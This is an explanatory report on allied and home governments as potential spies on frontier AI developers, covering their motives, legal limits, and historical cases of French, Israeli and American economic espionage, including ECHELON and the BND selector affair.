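# Allied and friendly governments as potential attackers of frontier AI developers

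## Friendly governments, their motives and their ways into a company

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Foreign intelligence services may want what these companies have, so the companies and their advisers plan security with states in mind. They usually name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For example, a 2025 article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks compares AI labs to private nuclear facilities and warns of Chinese espionage and sabotage.

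Other governments also run capable intelligence services, including allies of the developer's country and that country's own government. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, of the American research organisation RAND, sort attackers into five tiers by capability, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states, and a friendly state can be as capable as a hostile one.

### Allies, partners and the home state

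A developer's home state is the government with legal authority over it, usually the one where it has its headquarters. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its office address, so Anthropic's home state is the United States. The French developer Mistral's home state is France, and for it the United States is a friendly foreign government. A company can also answer to two governments, as Google DeepMind does because it has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

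A friendly state is an ally or security partner of the home state. Treaty allies, such as the members of NATO or Japan and the United States, have promised to defend each other. Security partners cooperate on arms, bases, intelligence or technology without such a promise, as Saudi Arabia has long done with the United States. Journalists often blur the difference. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026) calls Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar "allies", though their ties to Washington have rested more on arms sales and shared enemies than on a mutual-defence treaty.

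A friendly government may not stay friendly. Iran was a close security partner of the United States until its 1979 revolution, and the United States now lists it as a hostile state. A state can also be a friend in one matter and a worry in another. Gulf governments sign technology agreements with Washington, but The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* describes significant loopholes there in American rules against Chinese technology risks. A developer's relations with its own government can worsen too. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the president had ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using its models. These changes matter for security planning because an intelligence service that copies a file while its government is friendly still has the file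 if the friendship ends.

### What a developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions. Stealing weights is different from distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of someone else's model. The Reuters journalist Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation requires little more than an account with the developer, but it produces an imitation rather than the model itself.

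Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how that make training work. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, so an intelligence service can learn some of them through conversation. Weights lose much of their value once the developer releases a better model, but a good training method may stay useful for several generations of models. A state with its own researchers and computing capacity might therefore prefer the methods, while a state without them would get more from the weights.

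Developers also hold user data, such as the questions, contracts, source code and private confessions that people type into chatbots. Intelligence agencies have an evident use for this material. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 inquiry by the London campaign group Privacy International, found that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, including to map relationships and identify targets.

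The last thing of value is advance knowledge of what an unreleased model can do or what the company is about to sign. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, American prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, recorded a company meeting with a foreign government and photographed the terms of a deal. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

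### Motives

The simplest motive is catching up. A government that wants a national AI industry but has none near the frontier could save years by copying. Friendly states have a particular reason to want one, because they depend on models that another government can switch off. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that after such orders foreign customers might drift toward home-grown models. Most of that drift will surely involve no theft, but it makes copying more valuable.

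*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a reason to care about this kind of theft whoever commits it. It starts from a model of technology races in which a leader with a long lead has time to work on safety. Spies shorten the lead, and they also increase enmity between competitors, which makes accidents more likely. The point about the lead applies to an ally's spies as much as to an enemy's. The point about enmity probably applies less, since allies have other ties that help them get through a quarrel. The whole argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety, which it may not do.

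An intelligence service may also just want to know how far along a rival is. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the warning was urgent partly because models from China and from Japan, a US treaty ally, had closed the gap faster than intelligence agencies anticipated. Axios does not say that anyone spied on Japanese developers, and the agencies may have relied on published results. But agencies that have misjudged an ally's progress have a reason to watch it more closely. They would not need the model weights, since test scores, a release date or the notes of one meeting might be enough.

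An intelligence service may instead use a developer's product to spy on the company's customers. Such a service wants lasting access to their conversations and would prefer that the developer's systems keep working normally.

Sabotage means damaging a model, its training or the machines it runs on, and it requires the ability to change systems as well as read them. It is the least plausible motive for a friendly government. Being caught at sabotage would hurt an ally far more than being caught copying a file, and an ally can often get what it wants by asking. A developer's own government has even less need for sabotage because it can openly order a model off the market, as the Commerce Department's restrictions did in effect.

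### Ways into a company

There are three routes:

- Intrusion: a service breaks into the developer's computers, or taps the links between them, from outside.
- Insiders: a person with legitimate access, whether employee, contractor or new recruit, uses it for the service's purposes.
- Compelled access: a government requires the company, under a law or order that is often secret, to hand over data or alter a product.

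An intelligence service can also break in indirectly, by tampering with the equipment, software or encryption that a supplier sells to the developer. The developer then installs the weakness itself, which can happen even if it is careful.

Any competent intelligence service can try to break into a developer or recruit its staff, but only a government with jurisdiction can compel access. This means the home state above all, and also any state where the developer has staff, offices or data centres, so building abroad increases the number of governments that can compel access.

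Anthropic wrote in its filing to the American securities regulator that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The quoted sentence names no country. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation, attributes spying on American technology companies to China, but also to Russia, the Persian Gulf countries and rival firms. A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected "honey traps", in which an agent feigns romantic interest to get at secrets, had almost doubled in a year. Suspected cases are a weak measure, since a team that has started looking for honey traps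 will find more of them.

### What the law forbids

No general treaty forbids states to spy on each other. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an online guide from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. The experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method may. A majority added that calling an operation espionage does not excuse an act that would otherwise be illegal. The Pentagon's general counsel took a similar position in 2020, saying that "there is no anti-espionage treaty" and that states practise espionage too widely for a customary ban to exist.

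Some scholars disagree. *The Riddle of the Sands*, a law review article, argues that asking whether espionage as such is lawful hides the real question, which is whether a particular act against a particular state breaks a rule. By that test, it argues, peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful. The dispute is largely about how much weight to give to the fact that states spy constantly and seldom claim that the law forbids it. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) published the more common conclusion, that because states take part in spying and tolerate it, it is not a wrongful act for which a state must answer.

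In 2015 the G20 governments, among them France, Germany, Japan, Britain and Saudi Arabia, agreed that no country should conduct or support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise is political, and it covers only theft with that intent. An intelligence service that copied model weights for its own ministry's use, or read a developer's email to judge its progress, could say that it had no commercial intent. CCDCOE finds no general prohibition of economic espionage in existing international law, and considers it unclear whether the affected company could sue the spying state.

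That leaves the national laws of the target's country and of the spying country. Most countries make spying a crime and can punish the spies they catch, though they can only expel a diplomat whose government will not waive immunity. The spying country's laws on its own services mainly protect people at home, and even there they have gaps. Privacy International notes that in Britain, new rules on AI continue to exempt the intelligence agencies from many duties. An American developer can expect little protection from French or Israeli law against those countries' own services.

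Unlike other allies, the Five Eyes countries have a reputation for not spying on each other. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told The Cipher Brief that the Five Eyes agreement explicitly forbids members to monitor one another. James Clapper, a former American director of national intelligence, also denied that members spy on each other, explaining that with these partners "we can just ask each other".

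The written record is less firm. After allegations in 2013 that the American National Security Agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany demanded a "no-spy" agreement of its own. President Obama then said that the United States had no such agreement with anyone. In *No “No Spy” Agreements?*, the law professor Deeks (2014) found no no-spy clause in the declassified founding text of the Five Eyes. Canada's government had written of a "long-standing convention" against targeting one another's communications, and Obama's own review group described understandings with a very small number of governments, but no formal agreements. Deeks suggests that these are "gentleman's understandings", working arrangements without legal force.

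Her reading fits the evidence best, although not all the texts are public and a later clause could exist unseen. According to Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*, the latest version of the main agreement available in 2017 dated from 1955, and it took a lawsuit to bring out more documents. Against that, Statewatch's *UK-USA* presents a GCHQ document that describes targeting "Foreign national(s) overseas" in all five countries as lawful without specific authorisation. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, reads this as permission for Britain to spy on people in Australia. The document's title refers to "non-targetable" partner countries, so it may record a legal power that policy restrains, as one would expect if the restraint were a custom. A binding promise would also be hard to make. *Establish “No Spy Zones”?*, from the Federation of American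 Scientists, points to a little-noticed statute that could make it difficult for any American administration to accept new limits on collection against a foreign country.

Whatever its force, the custom covers five countries. Japan, Germany, France, Israel and the Gulf states are outside it.

### What the evidence can show

Evidence of spying between friendly governments comes from a few kinds of source, which differ in what they can prove. An indictment or bail filing shows what prosecutors allege, often in great detail, but only a conviction or a judge's finding shows that a court accepted it. Leaked agency documents show how a service described its own work in private. They are the most direct evidence of many operations, but they are incomplete, and the staff who wrote them may have wanted to advertise a success. Parliamentary and judicial inquiries can summon witnesses and documents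 at home, but foreign services can ignore their requests.

Companies know their own networks best but have strong reasons to say little. A securities filing is more reliable than a press statement because false statements in it carry legal penalties, but companies also use filings to list anything that might conceivably go wrong. Wording such as "have been targeted" describes an event, whereas "could pressure staff" describes a possible risk.

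All these sources probably undercount friendly operations. Governments gain from announcing that they have caught an enemy's agent, but have reasons to settle the matter quietly when the agent is an ally's. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how large the undercount is.

Nothing published by late November 2026 appears to confirm that a friendly intelligence service has stolen a frontier developer's weights. Alper writes that only a few cases of weight theft by anyone are known. She was reporting on letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Because that request covers hostile actors, a company that had caught an ally trying to access its weights could answer it in full without mentioning the ally.

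## French and Israeli spying on American firms, 1980s to 1996

The best-known cases of friendly governments spying on American companies date from the last years of the Cold War, and most involve France or Israel. Both countries made their own weapons and competed with American manufacturers to sell them abroad, so American technology saved them research costs and helped their exports.

### Pierre Marion's economic section

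President François Mitterrand put Pierre Marion in charge of French foreign intelligence in 1981. According to *Décès de Pierre Marion, premier directeur de la DGSE* (Guisnel, 2010), Marion's only previous intelligence experience was occasional volunteer help to the service. Ten years later, he told the American television network NBC that he had set up a section to collect the secrets of foreign companies, including American ones. He argued that France and the United States were political allies but competitors in business and technology.

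The next year, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, addressed the admission in testimony to a House subcommittee. In that testimony, *Economic Espionage*, Socolar (1992) said that a former director of the DGSE, as the French service has been called since 1982, had described one operation in detail. American, Soviet and French companies were competing to sell India fighter jets worth about a billion dollars. The DGSE compiled a secret dossier on the American and Soviet offers, and the makers of the French Mirage used it to win the contract. Socolar did not name the director, but the account fits Marion.

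Marion's admission that his service spied on an ally is good evidence that it did, but weaker evidence that the spying worked, since India may have had other reasons to prefer the Mirage. He may also have claimed too much credit for the section. Time's 1990 article *When Friends Become Moles* cites American officials who traced the programme, run by a unit called Service 7, to the late 1960s, so Marion probably expanded something he inherited.

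The same officials, whom Time magazine did not name, estimated that Service 7 broke into ten to fifteen rooms a day at large Paris hotels to copy visitors' papers. In a story that Time heard second-hand, an American executive noticed during a negotiation that the Frenchman across the table had a photocopy of his memo, including the notes he had written in the margin. The Frenchman admitted that a government official had given it to him.

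### IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning

Late in 1989, according to Time, American agents found evidence that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, had recruited staff in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other American electronics firms. American officials said the recruits' information on research and marketing went to Compagnie des Machines Bull, a struggling, largely state-owned French computer maker. A joint FBI and CIA team flew to Paris and told the French government what the agents had found. The companies dismissed the recruits, and the French magazine L'Express made the affair public in 1990.

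The service may have placed some of these people in the firms and recruited others who already worked there. According to Statewatch's *France*, the DGSE used both methods, offering graduates a deferment of military service if they took jobs at American technology companies and recruiting senior managers in those companies' French subsidiaries.

Socolar added the case of Corning, an American glass company that made optical fibre. A French employee of Corning in France sold the company's latest fibre secrets to the DGSE, which allegedly passed them to a French competitor. Neither Socolar nor Time mentions a prosecution in any of these cases, so no court has tested the evidence. Because Socolar took his examples from open sources, his testimony may partly repeat the press reports.

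Bull denied any relationship with the DGSE, though the company may not have known where its information originated. *French Espionage*, a paper from an American government website, asserts that the French government publicly acknowledged its operations for Bull against IBM and Texas Instruments. Marion's interview is an admission by a retired official rather than a government acknowledgment. The dismissals are better evidence than Bull's denial or Marion's admission, because they suggest that the employers, at least, found the FBI's case convincing.

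Companies also lost information through intercepted communications, with no recruit involved. Robert Courtney, a former IBM security official, alleged that the French had been intercepting IBM's transatlantic messages for years. According to *Corporate Targets*, a press article from about 1991, allied services could pick up satellite signals or tap calls and faxes as they passed through state-owned telephone exchanges. To test for interception, Courtney told a client to cable its European office about a price increase it did not intend to make, then watched whether the local competitor raised its price to the same figure. He said Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium also spied for their industries.

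### The 1993 target list

In April 1993 American newspapers published details of a leaked document that they attributed to French intelligence. It listed 49 American technology companies, 24 financial institutions and six federal agencies as targets. The CIA had warned companies on the list, and one of them, Hughes Aircraft, withdrew from that June's Paris Air Show. The list is evidence of what its writers wanted, but it does not establish how much they obtained.

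Few firms reacted as publicly as Hughes. Socolar told Congress that many victims kept quiet for fear of bad publicity, and that others never found out. Time reported that companies often declined to encrypt their messages even when it cost little, partly because this kind of theft is hard to see, since a company notices only that it has lost a contract. In the early 1980s Walter Deeley, a deputy director of the National Security Agency, started a secret programme that gave executives clearances and told them when foreign services were stealing from them.

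American officials contrasted this spying with their own practice. Socolar quoted the CIA's director, Robert Gates, as saying that American intelligence "does not, should not, and will not" spy for industry. France disputed this, and in 1995 it asked several Americans to leave the country over alleged political and economic spying.

### Recon/Optical and the fourteen boxes

The best-documented Israeli case began in October 1984, when Israel's defence ministry hired Recon/Optical, a camera maker near Chicago, to develop an airborne reconnaissance system for about $40 million, which American military aid would cover. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Criminality in Israeli Case, U.S. Aide Says*, jets flying inside Israel could have used the system to photograph targets more than 100 miles beyond the border. Three Israeli air force officers worked in Recon's plant to monitor the contract.

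By mid-1985 the camera could not meet its specifications. Recon made changes costing millions of dollars, Israel refused to pay for them, and in May 1986 the company stopped work. It ordered the officers out, and they left with fourteen cardboard boxes of documents. Recon's guards stopped them and confiscated most of the material. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's 1992 article *Arrow Project Manager Suspended Amid Charges of Bribery, Espionage* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that some of the papers, in Hebrew, described plans to steal Recon's camera technology.

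*Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (Clarke, 1998) reports that the stolen documents came to 50,000 pages. Clarke writes that the officers had been passing documents to El Op, a competing Israeli firm, for at least a year, and that the stolen optics apparently helped Israel build its Ofek-3 reconnaissance satellite. He also reports that an arbitration panel ordered Israel to pay Recon $3 million for acts that it called "perfidious". This would be the strongest finding against any friendly government in the period, but Clarke's sources for it were books and a trade newsletter, not the award itself. Socolar told Congress that the parties settled in 1991 and that the court records of the settlement remained sealed.

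The accounts differ more on whether there was a theft at all. In 1986 Recon's president, Larry Larson, accused Israel of "a giant conspiracy" to move the data to Israel and set up a company there. In 1992 a later president, William Evans, said the dispute had been strictly commercial and involved no theft or industrial espionage. The settlement may help explain the company's change of position, though nobody has published its terms. Another Recon executive, William Owens, complained that the company had begged for help in Washington and got none.

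American courts never ruled on the accusation. The only lawsuit with a published opinion, *Recon/Optical, Inc. v. Government of Israel* (Winter, 1987), concerned whether Israel could draw $21.5 million on a bank guarantee during arbitration, and the appeals court held that it could. Winter found no evidence that Israel had acted in bad faith, but he was considering its conduct over the contract and the guarantee, so his finding does not clear the officers. The US attorney in Chicago, Anton Valukas, said his office had found "no criminality" so far, and he called its work an evaluation rather than an investigation. Unnamed intelligence sources told reporters the same week that a newspaper account of the attempted theft was factually correct.

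Israel's defence ministry at first said that it had obtained any information about the camera legally, and JTA's *Federal Judge Rules in Favor of Israel in So-called Espionage Plot* quotes an Israeli description of the charges as "a desperate attempt to influence a commercial contract dispute". In 1992 the Israeli newspaper Ma'ariv reported instead that a low-ranking officer had done something foolish on his own. The air force had reprimanded a Major Harkabi and removed him from his post. Both sides' accounts therefore support the conclusion that an Israeli officer acted improperly at the plant. The claim that his government planned it depends on the Hebrew papers and the arbitrators' finding, neither of which the public has seen directly.

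### How Israel answered the Pollard arrest

Ma'ariv's account of a lone officer resembles the explanation Israel gave in a more serious case. In November 1985 the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, an American navy analyst who had sold Israel large quantities of classified documents. Israel apologised for the spying "to the extent that it did take place", called the operation unauthorised and promised to disband the unit responsible, a scientific intelligence office called Lakam. But it promoted Pollard's first handler, an air force officer, to command a major base, and he gave up the post only after American protests. In 1998 the government acknowledged that Pollard had been its agent.

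Clarke reports that the affair disrupted intelligence cooperation for some time, but that economic spying had little lasting effect on it. He also writes that the two countries had agreed in 1951 not to spy on each other.

### The testimony of February 1996

GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), a statement given to the Senate intelligence committee on 28 February, describes spying by five American allies. It draws on the FBI, the intelligence agencies and a classified interagency report of 1994, and identifies the countries only by letter. A note on the Federation of American Scientists' copy supplies four of the names and labels them "RUMINT", slang for rumour.

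| Country | Rumoured name | What the agencies told GAO |
|---|---|---|
| A | Israel | The most aggressive operations of any ally, aimed at military secrets and technology for its own use and for trade with other countries |
| B | France | A massive effort since the 1960s, aimed at technology rather than war plans, to keep its arms industry self-sufficient |
| C | Germany | Similar aims but less activity; its service helped a firm get technology for work on American missile defence |
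| D | Japan | No foreign intelligence service; the government obtains much of what private companies collect abroad |
| E | None given | No sign of spying on the United States, but a risk that technology sent there would leak to other countries |

Country A and Country B can be identified fairly safely as Israel and France. Clarke identifies Country A as Israel from press reports of the time, and he notes that the CIA publicly described both Israel and France in 1996 as "extensively engaged in espionage". GAO's examples also match the earlier Bull and Recon affairs. According to GAO, Country B recruited agents in the late 1980s at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms to help a struggling national company. Agents of Country A allegedly stole the plans of a reconnaissance system and gave them to a contractor in that country. The testimony is therefore not fully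 independent evidence, because it partly retells the earlier cases.

GAO's wording is also cautious. Five of its eight examples for Country A contain "allegedly", "suspected" or a reference to an investigation. One of the three firmer examples, the theft of technology for making gun barrels, resembles a case that went to court. According to Clarke, NAPCO, a Connecticut company, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting to Israel a process for plating tank barrels, and paid a $750,000 fine. The authorities prosecuted no Israelis.

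Such suspicion could also fall on the wrong people. Clarke recounts that a Defense Department profile of Israel listed "strong ethnic ties" in the United States as a help to Israeli intelligence gathering. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, protested, and the department conceded that Jewish Americans were not necessarily more susceptible than anyone else. Clarke also writes that David Tenenbaum, an army engineer, admitted in 1997 to giving classified data to Israeli officers. Prosecutors never charged him, and in 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that he had suffered religious discrimination.

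### The Economic Espionage Act

Freeh (1996), in *Economic Espionage*, speaking as director of the FBI on the day of GAO's testimony, warned senators of theft by foreign governments and their "agents and instrumentalities". The trade-secrets lawyer James Pooley told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that an FBI inquiry had found official programmes for stealing American trade secrets in a large number of countries, including several allies. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that autumn. It created two federal crimes:

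- Economic espionage (section 1831) is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. A person can get up to 15 years in prison.
- Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) needs no foreign government. The thief must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. The maximum is ten years.

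The benefit required by section 1831 does not have to be economic. The section would cover a spy who copied a company's secrets purely for a ministry's own use, but the G20 promise of 2015 would not.

A foreign instrumentality is any agency, institution, company or other body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. The definition matters because many governments collect through companies. Bull, whose main owner was the French state, would very probably have qualified. Hitachi is a harder case. Its employees pleaded guilty in 1982 to conspiring to transport stolen IBM designs, but Socolar warned that Japan's close ties between government and industry made it difficult to tell whether the state had any part in such thefts. Without proof that it did, prosecutors would have to use section 1832.

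Most of the prominent prosecutions under section 1831 have concerned China. The defendants include Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer convicted in 2009; Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft-engine technology; and Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets.

Friendly states have figured in American economic espionage cases, but prosecutors have not proved in any well-known case that one sponsored the theft. The first indictment under section 1831, in 2001, accused two Japanese scientists over genetic materials taken from a research laboratory in Cleveland. Prosecutors alleged that the theft would benefit Riken, a research institute that the Japanese government funds. One of the men pleaded guilty only to lying to the FBI. A Tokyo court refused to extradite the other, Takashi Okamoto, because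 it doubted that he had meant to benefit Riken.

In the second case, Elliott Doxer, who worked in finance at the internet company Akamai, wrote to the Israeli consulate in Boston in 2006 and offered it company information. An FBI agent posing as an Israeli collected his deliveries for about eighteen months. Doxer pleaded guilty to economic espionage in 2011. Prosecutors thanked Israel for its cooperation and did not accuse it of any offence.

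South Korea's Kolon Industries pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to steal DuPont's secrets for making Kevlar, a fibre used in body armour. Prosecutors charged the company under the ordinary provision on trade-secret theft and did not name any government.

Few of these cases involve friendly sponsors, but that is only weak evidence that friendly governments stopped spying. Prosecutors need approval from senior Justice Department officials to bring a case under section 1831, and those officials can decide to spare an ally. In addition, the Act covers conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone takes a step to further the crime in the United States. It would still not cover a French employee who sold Corning's secrets to the DGSE in France if no such step took place.

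## American interception of European companies and governments

While American officials complained about France and Israel, many Europeans suspected the United States of spying on European companies. Much of the suspicion concerned ECHELON, the usual name for a system the Five Eyes countries used to intercept satellite communications. The British journalist Duncan Campbell described it in a 1999 study for the European Parliament. In July 2000 the Parliament set up a temporary committee to find out whether the system existed and what it was for.

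### The European Parliament's inquiry

The committee's rapporteur, Schmid (2001), concluded in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* that the system's existence was "no longer in doubt" and that it intercepted private and commercial messages. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Echelon interception system*, the committee had no formal proof and relied on the sites and antennas of listening stations, declassified American documents, and consistent statements from former intelligence staff and others. The European Parliament (2001) adopted the resolution that September by 367 votes to 159.

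Schmid thought the system was weaker than some newspapers had claimed. Satellites carried only a small share of traffic in busy regions, the Five Eyes countries could tap cables only to a limited extent, and they had too few analysts to read most of what they intercepted. He also thought interception would yield industrial secrets mostly by chance, because companies keep them in-house. The exceptions were when firms passed work between Europe, America and Asia, held videoconferences, or had negotiators abroad who needed to consult head office.

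The best-known allegations were of that last kind. In 1994 the European aircraft maker Airbus lost a Saudi order worth about $6 billion to American manufacturers. Schmid's table of published accounts has two entries for this case. According to a German business magazine, the NSA intercepted faxes and calls to pass their contents to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. Campbell, citing American newspapers, wrote that the NSA was looking for bribes. The French electronics company Thomson-CSF lost a $1.4 billion contract to monitor the Amazon basin to the American firm Raytheon after President Clinton complained to Brazil. Schmid's sources also disagree about this case, specifically about whether Raytheon received any intercepted material.

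The evidence is weakest for Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines. According to some accounts, the NSA passed Enercon's designs to an American competitor, Kenetech. According to others, an engineer passed on details and a Kenetech employee photographed the turbine, which would explain the loss without any interception. The claim about the NSA comes from newspapers, one of which attributed it to an NSA employee.

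Schmid took all these cases from the press and books, and he did not verify them. The resolution states that no case of interception for the benefit of American firms "has been substantiated". Telepolis' *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up* notes that the specific accounts of lost European contracts first appeared in the American press, while the Clinton administration wanted credit for helping business. Those accounts stopped when Europe became alarmed. Officials who want credit may exaggerate, but they have little reason to invent an interception that would embarrass them abroad. The interceptions are therefore more credible than the claim that they won the contracts.

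### Woolsey's reply

James Woolsey, who directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, largely confirmed the interception at a State Department briefing in March 2000. He said that American intelligence had targeted foreign companies to find out who was breaking sanctions, who was selling technology that could be used for weapons of mass destruction, and who was paying bribes (Woolsey, 2000, *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*). He noted that Campbell's own accounts of Airbus and Thomson-CSF mentioned bribery.

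Ten days later Woolsey made the same argument more rudely in a Wall Street Journal article headlined "Why We Spy on Our Allies", which *Ex-CIA chief on Echelon* (McCullagh, 2000) reproduces in full. He told Europeans that most of their technology "just isn't worth our stealing" and that America had spied on them "because you bribe". He said that when the government caught a European firm bribing, it told the American competitor nothing. Instead, he said, an ambassador or senior official would complain to the government whose official was taking the money, and that government might then give all or part of the contract to the best bidder, American or not.

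This procedure could still win contracts for American firms, and was meant to help them when a rival had cheated. Schmid reported an estimate from American sources that such surveillance could be worth up to $7 billion in contracts. He also doubted that only Europeans needed watching, since Transparency International's 1999 index of exporters' willingness to bribe ranked Germany and the United States equal ninth among 19 countries. By then the OECD countries had also agreed to make bribing foreign officials a crime, so the police could deal with bribery.

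Schmid was also suspicious of the Advocacy Center, an office in the US Commerce Department that helps American firms win foreign contracts. Minutes from 1994 show that CIA staff attended a government group on trade with Indonesia, where one of them suggested listing the main competitors for each project as background information. The Center cancelled its meeting with the committee, and Schmid assumed that it had something to hide. Woolsey said that anyone could read about contracts open for bids in an Indonesian newspaper. The minutes do not show where the information on competitors came from, so they are compatible with both views.

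A reporter asked Woolsey what would happen if the agencies came across technical information about a European product by accident. He conceded that someone in the government might use it for a government purpose, such as a trade negotiation, though he doubted that analysts would spend time on it. The only use he ruled out was giving it to a company. He also argued that American firms had no need of foreign secrets because they led in computing and software. That reason would no longer apply wherever a foreign firm took the lead.

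### The CIA in Paris, 1995

The five Americans France asked to leave in 1995 had used human sources rather than interception. Four were CIA officers at the embassy, and the fifth was a woman working under cover as the representative of an American foundation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995), part of their task was to find out how strong France's position was in negotiations over television and telecommunications. France wanted to restrict imports of American programmes.

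The woman met Henri Plagnol, a civil servant who briefly advised Prime Minister Édouard Balladur, at a UNESCO reception. Plagnol admitted taking about $400 from her for a five-page paper on France and NATO, according to a leaked French counterintelligence report described in *Resentment over U.S.-French Spy Flap Could Last Years* (Drozdiak, 1995). He then worked as a double agent, reportedly receiving $1,000 in cash at each of several hotel meetings. Plagnol said everything he told the Americans was already in the newspapers.

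American sources later gave another motive in the Los Angeles Times' *Botched French Mission a Cautionary Tale for CIA* (1996). They said the CIA wanted to check whether France was keeping its promise to stop spying on American companies. Both motives may be true, and neither involves stealing a company's technology. The French government had reasons to publicize the affair, as a presidential election was weeks away and a wiretapping scandal was damaging Balladur. The CIA suspended nearly all its operations in France for a time. Officials on both sides expected cooperation between the services to suffer for years.

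### Petrobras and the French export contracts

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. They led to reports on the taps between Google's data centres and on GCHQ's intrusion at the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom, and they also identified a company as an American target. That September the Brazilian television network Globo showed slides from an NSA training course on how to enter private computer networks, which used Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, as one of its examples. Petrobras was about to take part in the auction of a very large offshore field.

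The slides did not show what the NSA had taken or who had received it. President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive was economic, and she postponed a state visit to Washington. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, replied that the agencies collected economic information to get early warning of financial crises and to understand other countries' policies, and that they did not steal trade secrets for American companies. The slides fit both accounts equally well, because a state oil company is a plausible source on government policy as well as a commercial rival.

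The order on French contracts is stronger evidence because it shows what the agency was asked to look for. The 2012 order, which WikiLeaks published in June 2015 with the French outlets Libération and Mediapart, asked for reports on French proposals and negotiations for foreign contracts worth $200 million or more, in fields including telecommunications, energy, transport and health care. The listed recipients included the Commerce Department and the Treasury.

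The published text of the order did not limit the search to bribery, sanctions or weapons, so Woolsey's three reasons do not cover it. It also did not direct anyone to pass the results to American firms. It asked for information about bids and negotiations rather than designs, and a government could use that information to lobby for its own exporters without sharing it with them. American officials did not confirm that the order was genuine.

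### The selector affair

Germany supplied the most detailed evidence of how the NSA's searches worked, because its foreign intelligence service, the BND, had been running them. Under a 2002 agreement, the two services cooperated at Bad Aibling, a listening station in Bavaria that the Americans handed over in 2004. Schmid's table had already included a claim that the NSA used the station to intercept a Volkswagen videoconference for the benefit of General Motors.

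The searches used selectors, which are identifiers such as phone numbers, email addresses and internet addresses that pick out one person's or organisation's messages from a mass of traffic. The process had four steps:

1. The NSA put its selectors on a server, and the BND's computers fetched new ones several times a day.
2. Filters removed those that pointed to Germans or to protected German interests, and staff could block others.
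3. The BND ran the remaining selectors against the communications it intercepted, mostly satellite traffic from places such as Afghanistan.
4. It passed the matches to the NSA.

The filter was the weak point because it could recognize a German phone number by its country code but could not determine the owner's nationality from a ".com" email address or a device identifier. The NSA supplied millions of selectors, too many for the BND to examine by hand.

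BND staff noticed as early as 2005 that some selectors referred to EADS, the European aerospace group that is now Airbus, and to its helicopter subsidiary Eurocopter. The German press made this public in April 2015. The government admitted "technical and organisational deficits" at the BND, and Airbus filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown. The BND asked the NSA to justify each internet selector, and when the NSA did not, the BND stopped running them for some months.

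The government appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired federal judge, to examine the just under 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected. He reported in October 2015 that the NSA had clearly broken the 2002 agreement, which allowed European targets only on a few subjects such as terrorism. Most of what he found concerned European governments, and only a small part concerned companies. Neither he nor the majority on the Bundestag's committee of inquiry established that the NSA had taken a firm's secrets for an American competitor. EADS and Eurocopter made military aircraft for export, so an interest in arms sales could explain the selectors aimed at them without any commercial motive.

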